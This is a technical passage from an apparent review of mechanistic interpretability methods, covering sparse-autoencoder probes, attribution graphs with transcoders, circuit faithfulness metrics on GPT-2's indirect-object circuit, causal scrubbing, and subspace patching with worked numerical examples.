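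These probes had to use a small number of features, so their failures could come from that limit and not from the SAE's error. A linear probe on the entire reconstruction is a better test of the error. It scored 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on new ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data reduced the second gap to 0.039. Since the activation is the reconstruction plus the error, the error must contain information that helps to detect harmful intent. The gap is small on familiar prompts, so an SAE could look adequate in an ordinary test and perform worse when users change their methods.

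Smith and colleagues offer three tentative explanations. The dictionary may lack directions that matter for harmful intent, or it may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. This last explanation would explain why probes with few features fail, but not why probes score lower on the whole reconstruction.

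The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, the team noticed an SAE feature for question marks that separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training any of the probes, so the ordinary probe benefited from the SAE too. They still recommend SAEs for this kind of exploration, though other researchers have found similar flaws in data with simpler methods.

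The result comes from only one task on one model, but it fits with other work. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler methods, even under difficult conditions, and that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks researchers care about. After their own results and several similar ones, Smith and colleagues made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They recommended that anyone continuing with it spend less effort on reducing error at a given sparsity and more on finding out what SAEs miss.

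## Attribution graphs that carry the error along

Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which other features and the output. The graph also has separate nodes for whatever the features miss, so the error stays in the explanation, labelled but not described.

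### From transcoders to a replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not what the next MLP does with it. Because the MLP is nonlinear, the effect of one feature on a later one depends on which other features are active. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP, using a few active features to predict the MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) developed the idea to find connections between features that hold on every input, not just one.

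Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ), and ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,ℓ′→ℓ · a_ℓ′, summed over layers ℓ′ up to ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. A transcoder for an 18-layer research model, with 10 million features and 88 active per token, had an error of about 11.5%.

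The full replacement model uses these predictions in place of every MLP and computes attention as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be different on ordinary text. Errors also build up from layer to layer, because earlier errors distort the input to each later layer's features.

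### Making the match exact on one prompt

A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They run the original network and record its attention patterns, the divisors in its normalisation steps and, at every layer and position, the transcoder's error:

e_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ,

where y_ℓ is the MLP's true output. The local replacement model treats the recorded patterns and divisors as constants and adds e_ℓ back at each layer. After the first MLP it therefore has ŷ₁ + e₁ = y₁, exactly what the original had. The next layer receives the correct input, its features take the same strengths as before, and adding e₂ gives y₂. The same happens at every layer up to the output.

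The final match would be exact with any transcoder, however bad. If the features predicted zero everywhere, the error e would be the MLP's entire output. The match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything.

Holding attention and normalisation constant, as Golden did for the detached Jacobian, makes the input to each feature a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of node s to node t is

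A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the strength of s and w(s→t) is the weight of all the linear routes between them, through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest outputs. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, since nothing in the explanation accounts for where an error came from.

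### A small graph and its two scores

One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts is the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". A much simplified graph for it, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| From | To | Contribution | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word "Copenhagen" | Copenhagen feature | 5 | 100% |
| Copenhagen feature | Denmark feature | 6 | 75% |
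| Error node 1 | Denmark feature | 2 | 25% |
| Denmark feature | Output "Denmark" | 8 | 80% |
| Error node 2 | Output "Denmark" | 2 | 20% |

The output's logit is 8 + 2 = 10, as in the original network. Without the error nodes, the Denmark feature would have a strength of 6 and the logit would be 6, so another word with a logit of 7 would rank higher. The full replacement model can therefore give a wrong answer even though features supply most of the input to every node.

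The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the prompt's words and travels only through features. Here the word contributes 1 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, error node 1 contributes 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and error node 2 contributes the remaining 0.2. The total is 1, so the score is 0.6.

The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The output itself has weight 1 and a share of 0.8. The Denmark feature has weight 0.8 and a share of 0.75, and the Copenhagen feature has weight 0.6 and a share of 1. The score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 2.4, or about 0.83. This is higher than the replacement score because completeness gives partial credit to nodes whose input comes partly from errors, whereas the replacement score excludes all influence that passes through an error at any point.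 On one real prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80.

Both scores ignore whether a contribution is positive or negative. If a feature contributes 10 to the output and two errors contribute 5 and −5, the errors cancel but still count as half of the total. The scores also count a feature as explained even if nobody knows what it represents, so they don't measure how much researchers understand.

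### Pruning the graph and testing it

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. Pruning lowers the completeness score if the pruned nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes (the default setting) scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

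The pruned graph is a hypothesis about the original network, which researchers test by changing features in that network. On "36+59=", the graph for Haiku shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The model does seem to use separate paths, but the exact rule for combining them is less certain.

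Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original network. That is a good result, but some of the tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to appear because it follows from the transcoder's own weights, so only effects further along the chain are a real test. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero did too little, and they usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

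A stricter test makes the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compares the results. One layer later, the resulting shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew much larger over more layers, and the shifts differed even more in size than in direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors cause much of the mismatch in size.

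The error nodes probably contribute too, because they stay fixed when everything else changes. In the small graph, removing the Copenhagen feature leaves the Denmark feature at 2 and the output at 4. But Engels and colleagues found that about half of a sparse autoencoder's error can be predicted from the activation. If transcoder errors behave similarly, error node 1 may well depend on "Copenhagen" too. If it fell to zero along with the feature, the output would be 2, and the graph would have mispredicted the intervention despite matching the original run exactly.

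### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction is their own judgement rather than a score, and the published case studies come from the successful quarter. Ameisen and colleagues add that even these case studies describe only part of the computation, since they leave out the error nodes and many of the features.

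When a graph fails, the error nodes at least show where. In one case, the model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. A graph without error nodes would have shown the refusal features without indicating that their origin was missing.

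Other gaps are not marked in the graph. It includes only active features, although the output can also depend on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph leaves them out by default. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

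### The same output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can also predict an MLP's output perfectly while computing it differently, as in the earlier example with two pairs of true-or-false inputs. The error is then zero, so both scores can be perfect even if the graph misrepresents how the network computes its output.

Olah produced this in a single-layer network that computes the absolute value of each entry of its input. The network uses two ReLU units per entry, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same units. Olah then made the input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) account for 5% of the training data, and the transcoder developed a feature that activated on p and output the answer. The network has no such unit and treats p like any other input. The sparsity penalty favoured the new feature because reproducing p with the network's own method takes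 three active features, while memorising it takes one.

Suppose a memorising feature f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) writes its strength to the first three outputs. At p it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If x₁ drops to 0.9, the network gives (0.9, 1, 1) but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The feature therefore matches the network's output at p but not its response to a small change in the input.

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds this difference to the training objective:

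‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖².

Calculating the full Jacobian would take too much compute, so training compares how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature but left the features for the first three entries slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and sees two problems with applying the method more widely. A transcoder might satisfy the new term with features that have large weights but are barely active. Also, when a network's neurons each serve several features, part of the MLP's Jacobian is a side effect of that sharing, and a good transcoder should not copy that part.

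Training gives cross-layer transcoders an additional incentive to skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* traces this to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. One feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features of strength 1 have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature does the later layers' work. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, which are trained to write only to their own layer, did not show this imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, but it built up evenly in the per-layer graphs.

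This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models, and some of the shortening is deliberate. Many networks strengthen the same feature over several layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent that as one step. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph contains a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merges into the first layer. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the merging also hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, which would be unfaithful if the original network has that chain.

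The replacement score doesn't establish which kind of transcoder is better. On the prompt where the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, the per-layer ones scored 0.37. But each extra step can add error, so a transcoder can score higher by leaving out steps that the network takes. When Ameisen and colleagues compared responses to interventions, a closer test of faithfulness, the two kinds did about equally well.

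### What fixed attention patterns hide

An attribution graph holds the attention patterns constant, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the network moved it. For example, when a text about visits to Aunt Sally later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to it. When Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list but omits the step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes the graphs essentially useless on many prompts. The scores do not reflect the problem, because a fixed attention pattern is not an error node.

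Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. Before attention patterns become proportions, each head computes a score for how strongly one position should attend to another. In the simplest design the score is a product of the two activations:

score = x_q · W x_k,

where x_q is the activation at the position that is looking, x_k the activation at the position it may look at, and W a matrix belonging to the head. If each activation is a sum of features plus an error, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features, along with terms for the errors and offsets. These are second-order effects of the kind a Jacobian misses, and there are many of them. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs to consider for a single score, so the researchers list the largest.

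In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from those heads' attention scores, the model gave generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer.

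The method also gave an unexpected result when Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' scores was enough to change the answer from yes to no. There was no clear sign that Haiku first recalled the banana's colour and then compared it with the colour in the question.

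Kamath and colleagues needed readable features between every pair of layers to work out which heads carried a connection, so they used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders. As a result, the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, and the graph may describe them accurately only very close to the prompt being studied. Error nodes still hid part of how the model arrived at the "correct answer" feature. The list of pairs explains a head's score for one position, but attention also depends on the scores of the other positions, so a position can get the most attention just because the others score badly.

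A head may also do other things on other prompts. Kamath and colleagues name each head after its role on the prompt they are studying, and do not generally expect that role to be its only one. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating heads, similar in concept to displays of where a feature is active across the full range of data.

### Replacing attention as well

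Researchers can try to rebuild attention from readable features instead of explaining the original attention patterns afterwards. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides attribution graphs built this way for Qwen3-1.7B, based on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The graphs combine attention features with MLP transcoders in what the team calls a complete replacement model, and they list the feature pairs that cause an attention feature to attend from one position to another.

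In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (November 2026) set out to replace every attention and MLP component of GPT-2 and then find the features behind a chosen behaviour. The method uses three kinds of transcoder at each layer: one for the scores that determine where heads attend, one for the information they carry, and one for the MLP. For the scores, separate sets of features rebuild the two vectors that each head multiplies together, usually with 10 to 20 features active per token. The replacement then computes its own attention patterns, so changing a feature can change where a head attends, which is impossible in a graph with fixed patterns.

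"Complete" here means that every component has a readable substitute, not that the substitutes are exact. Each transcoder still leaves an error, and errors in attention scores can have large effects because the scores pass through an exponential function. If two positions have equal scores, a head divides its attention evenly between them, but an error of 1 in one score changes the split to 73% and 27%, and every later layer then receives a different mixture of information.

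## Circuits tested by replacing everything outside them

Circuit tracing trains new, more readable components to stand in for parts of a network. A researcher can instead choose a circuit from the network's own components and replace the activations of all the others with values that contain no information about the task. If the circuit still does the task, the other components are presumably not needed for it. But the result depends heavily on the replacement values, and more than one circuit can pass the test.

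### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues proposed for the name task in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". A model can do this in three steps: identify the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that appear to carry out these steps.

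| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
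| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Movers are missing |

The S-Inhibition heads could steer attention away from the word "John" or from the place where it first appeared. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences where one or both were changed. The logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each signal is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. Reversing both gives a prediction of −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The model therefore relies mainly on where the repeated name first appeared.

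To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. They did the same for the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. These averages still indicate that the sentence contains names, but not which one is repeated. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance while using 1.1% of its head-position pairs.

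That 87% measures only the attention heads' contribution, because all the MLPs kept running. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect, but removing all of them together brought the logit difference to −1.1, so the model scored the wrong name above the right one. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role to later work.

### Where the circuit fell short

A smaller circuit, with 13 heads and no Backup or Negative Name Movers, came even closer to the model's logit difference. It missed by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation, even though it omits ten heads with a known effect on the output.

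The completeness test is meant to address this problem by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model and comparing the results. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups, the 26-head circuit performed about as well as the model, while the 13-head circuit performed much worse. They then searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time. For some of these sets, the 26-head circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the 13-head circuit did about as badly. One such set contained two Name Movers, two Induction heads and a Previous Token head. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks, but they are hard to identify from the damaging sets, which mix many kinds of head.

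The circuit passed the minimality test, but the standard was low. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. With that set removed, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, and two of the Backup Name Movers barely exceeded that.

All such tests are harder to interpret because other components can compensate for the ones removed. Knocking out the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that this also happens on ordinary text when a single head is removed, although the repair is noisy and incomplete. Normalisation may account for 30% of the repair, since removing a head changes the divisor and so rescales the output of every other component. An ablation therefore measures a head's contribution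 after the rest of the network has adjusted to its absence, which can be much less than its normal contribution.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence itself was not the cause. This is good evidence for the three-step description, though some heads attended to the second "Mary" in a way the original analysis doesn't cover.

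### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested their results in the same way. Two of the choices are particularly important:

- **The replacement value.** Zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on a component's usual average. The average keeps whatever is constant across the reference sentences. A value from another input also keeps the normal variation.
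- **Components or connections.** Replacing a component's output changes it for every later part of the network. Replacing a connection changes only what one later part receives from it.

A small example shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose the logit difference is A + B + R, where A and B are the contributions of two heads and R is the remainder. On the test sentence, A is 3 and R is 1. Head B is a backup that contributes 3 − A, which is 0 here, so the total is 4. The proposed circuit includes the connections from both heads to the output but omits the connection through which A suppresses B. On the reference sentences, A is 0, while R is 1 on half of them and −3 on the other half.

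| Replacement | Components outside the circuit | Connections outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 (75%) | 6 (150%) |
| Average | 2 (50%) | 5 (125%) |
| Value from one reference sentence | 4 or 0 (100% or 0%) | 7 or 3 (175% or 75%) |

When the researcher replaces components, B still receives the real output of A and adds nothing to the output, but when the researcher replaces connections, B receives a 0 from A and adds 3. Depending on the method, the researcher could report that the circuit recovers 50% or 150% of the model's performance.

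The real circuit's scores change in a similar way. They rose substantially when Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead of components. When the test also specified positions, the median was well over 100%, even though this version best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. The Backup Name Movers might be part of the reason, since they become active when the Name Movers' output is missing, but Miller and colleagues do not identify the cause. Using replacement values from individual sentences gave lower scores than using averages, though the difference was statistically clear only when components were replaced. Scores also fell when the test ignored positions, and rose when the averages came from more sentences.

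The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. If the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives a substantially higher score for their circuit too. On a few sentences, the circuit's score was in the tens of thousands of percent. A good average can therefore hide large errors in both directions, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to predict the model's behavior on a particular sentence.

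A score above 100% usually means that the circuit leaves out something that lowers the output. Removing the two Negative Name Movers from the 26-head circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, or 114% of the model's. A researcher who treats higher scores as better would discard two heads that the model uses. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores much further from 100%, with 348% for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70M and 7% for one in Gemma. Including more features brought these scores closer to 100%, but slowly and unevenly.

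### The replacement helps to define the task

No single choice of replacement is correct for every purpose. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program instead of training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with zero destroys information the program needs, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit. It does not belong if the replacement is its value on another input, because that value is identical.

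Earlier researchers tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on this model, and all three appeared to make mistakes. The methods replaced values in the model with values from other inputs, but the researchers compared the results with the circuit needed when values are replaced with zeros. When Miller and colleagues compared against the circuit for values from other inputs, and applied all three methods to connections, every method recovered that circuit perfectly.

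In GPT-2's name task, replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros would test whether the circuit includes whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing them with averages over other sentences with names leaves that information in place, so it tests only the choice between the names. Both are reasonable things to test, but a score on one is not evidence about the other.

The replacement values can also favor a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. If researchers replace all of the model's activations with averages, accuracy falls to about a third, the same as guessing. If they instead use values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy falls to zero, because those values favor the other sport. A circuit tested with the second method has to overcome a misleading signal,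 which is harder than working without information from the rest of the model.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit test checks which components a task needs, but not whether the researcher has described them correctly. The score would still be 87% if the descriptions of the Duplicate Token heads and the Name Movers in the table above were swapped. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test, developed at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues studied the name task. The researcher has to state what each part computes, and the test then replaces activations inside the circuit as well as outside it.

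Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer yes if either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results and part C is irrelevant. One round of the test goes as follows:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes.
2. For D, pick a random input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
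3. For A, pick a random input whose first number is above 3, as it is in (8, 0, 4). Take the other two numbers, which A supposedly ignores, from an unrelated input.
4. For B, pick an input whose second number is not above 3, again as in (8, 0, 4), and treat the other numbers in the same way.
5. For C, use its activation on any random input.
6. Let D combine these activations, and compare the final output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

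If the hypothesis is correct, the network should still answer yes, even though almost nothing in it comes from the original input. The researcher repeats the test many times and measures the average loss, a penalty for wrong or underconfident answers. The score is how much of the intact network's advantage over some baseline remains after the replacements, expressed as a fraction.

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses balances. According to the hypothesis, two heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses and check that the sequence starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early. The score was 88% when the hypothesis specified how the two counting heads get their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it specified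 both.

The 72% is less impressive than it sounds because it is measured against a very bad baseline. The loss was 4.30 with randomly shuffled answers, 1.22 in the full test and 0.0003 for the intact model. A model that ignored its input and gave every sequence the same probability of being balanced would have had a loss of 0.57, which is better than the result of the full test. The loss in the full test is high partly because the model still gives high probabilities to wrong answers, which the loss penalises heavily.

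The method was harder on a well-known explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now ends in "Durs", such a head predicts "ley". In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The induction head compares this information with the current token, attends to the match, and copies the token it finds there. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this in a two-layer model without MLPs, with these results:

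| Part of the explanation under test | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| What the head copies comes only from the token itself | 90% |
| What it matches against comes only from the previous-token head | 79% |
| What it searches for comes only from the current token | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

The researchers then loosened the hypothesis. The combined score rose to 62% when they accounted for how much the first-layer heads attend to the current and previous tokens on average, and to 76% when they let the head use the last three tokens. Some first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head untouched gave a score of 91%, but a hypothesis that leaves more of the network untouched explains less of it. The researchers preferred a version that scored 86% and treated the heads that attend to earlier copies as if they attended only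 to the current token. The standard explanation identified a real mechanism, but the induction heads in this model also used information that it leaves out.

Variengien, one of Wang's coauthors, ran the same kind of test on the indirect-object circuit, leaving all the MLPs intact and scrubbing every attention head outside the circuit. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later described the results on this task as mediocre.

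Shlegeris also came to doubt that anyone knew what the percentages meant, and wrote that the team had abandoned interpretability research because of the negative results. In Shlegeris's view, nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Another researcher replied that the explanation of a small network trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same test. This is consistent with Shlegeris's claim, since that network is a toy model.

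A high score would not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Redwood Research points out that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, like a and b, which were always equal in the earlier example. An explanation can also score too well by ignoring components that suppress the right answer. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add to the hypothesis the details that change the result most. A proof that bounds the remainder's effect would avoid the need to choose a replacement, but researchers have produced such proofs only for small networks.

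### Different circuits that pass the same tests

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does, as in the earlier toy network with two minimal circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked this in networks small enough that every possible circuit could be listed. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which has only four possible inputs. Many circuits inside it gave the right answer on all four.

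Each of these circuits also had several valid interpretations. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if outputs above 0.3 count as 1, and AND if only outputs above 0.7 do. Méloux and colleagues accepted an interpretation only if it also fitted what the later neurons did with the value. This excluded some interpretations but usually left more than one.

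They then worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. A network could compute XOR as "x or y, but not both", or it could compute "x without y" and "y without x" separately and return true if either holds. To test an algorithm, the researchers changed one of its intermediate values, made the matching change in the network, and checked that the two outputs still agreed. Two different algorithms passed with perfect scores, each at several locations in the same network.

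These explanations can't all be correct if the aim is to say which steps the network takes. Méloux and colleagues discuss a more relaxed view, in which an explanation only has to support good predictions or successful interventions, and several can do that. Even then, the choice between them matters because they may disagree on untested inputs.

The result comes from networks with very few possible inputs, and more varied inputs would probably rule out many of the candidate circuits. But a large model also has far more candidates, too many to list. A search that returns one circuit doesn't show how many others would have scored as well.

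In a series of forum posts in 2026, one author tried to choose between two such candidates in another small XOR network. Both gave the right answer on all four inputs. The author then added random noise to the inputs and tried values far outside the normal range, such as (0, 10). Both candidates still behaved much like the full network, and neither was clearly better. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the tests did separate the leading candidates, but one did better with noise and the other with unusual inputs.

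Interventions did only slightly better. The author changed neurons inside or outside the candidate circuits, using either normal or extreme values:

| | Normal values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons inside the circuit | One candidate followed the network slightly better | Most candidates passed |
| Neurons outside the circuit | Both passed | Both failed |

The average favoured one candidate, but the author didn't consider the difference large enough to decide. Extreme values inside the circuit were uninformative, probably because the neurons' outputs level off at high and low inputs. The failures outside the circuit are harder to assess. They show that the excluded neurons can affect the answer, but the values that make them do so may never occur in normal use.

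It may be easier to find out whether two models work the same way than to explain how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit. They then check whether the variants of one model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model. On the name task, the similarity score averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. However, it first needs a circuit for each model, so an error about which components are irrelevant would carry over into the comparison.

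### How benchmarks deal with these problems

Shared benchmarks at least make researchers test their circuits in the same way. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability that includes the name task, provides separate data for finding circuits, adjusting the method and testing the result. One of its test sets is private, so researchers have to submit their circuits to be scored on it. This discourages them from fitting a circuit to the test sentences, but even if a circuit scores well on the private set, many others could too.

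Some researchers also check whether a method finds the circuit that Wang and colleagues published. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a method that traces whole paths from input to output and recovered this circuit. The result is reassuring, but the published circuit is a poor standard for judging methods. Wang and colleagues' own tests showed that it is incomplete, and they might have found different connections with a different replacement value.

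The circuit is also well known enough that AI models can recall it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the circuit by GPT-5. The model named the main groups of heads and gave two correct examples of Induction heads, but it wrongly said that the S-Inhibition heads lower the repeated name's score directly. An AI agent could therefore appear to discover much of the circuit by recalling the original paper, so a fair test needs unpublished circuits.

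Other proposals deal with uncertainty about the circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* develops statistical tests of preserved behaviour, localisation and minimality and applies them to six published circuits. *ScrubID identifiability aware auditing for mechanistic interpretability* measures how much the best-scoring circuits disagree, whether repeated searches find the same one, and whether a component necessary in one circuit is unnecessary in another. Reporting these measures alongside a faithfulness score would let readers know when a circuit has alternatives, but only if the search had found some of them.

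## Subspaces that steer behaviour without being what the network uses

Circuit tests replace whole heads and MLPs, but one component usually handles several concepts. To isolate a single concept, researchers patch one direction inside a component and leave the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that the output can change as predicted even if the network doesn't represent the concept along that direction, because the patch may work through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

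### A patch that works through an unused route

Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes only the activation's reading along d. If the base is the activation being changed and the source is the one that supplies the new reading, then

patched = base + (source · d − base · d) × d.

Take a small network whose input x is 1 or −1 and whose hidden layer has three entries:

- **w** equals x, and the output depends on it.
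- **u** also equals x, but nothing downstream reads it.
- **v** is 0 on all real data, although the output would respond if it changed.

The output is w + 2v, which always equals x. Suppose a researcher wants the network to treat an input of 1 as −1. Patching w does this through the network's normal computation, but patching along the diagonal between u and v gives the same output. The base has (u, v) = (1, 0) and the source has (u, v) = (−1, 0). Their projections onto (1, 1)/√2 are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch subtracts (1, 1) from the base and leaves (0, −1). Since w is still 1, the output becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1.

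| Patch from x = −1 into x = 1 | w, u, v afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| w | −1, 1, 0 | −1 |
| u | 1, −1, 0 | 1 |
| v | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Both u and v | 1, −1, 0 | 1 |
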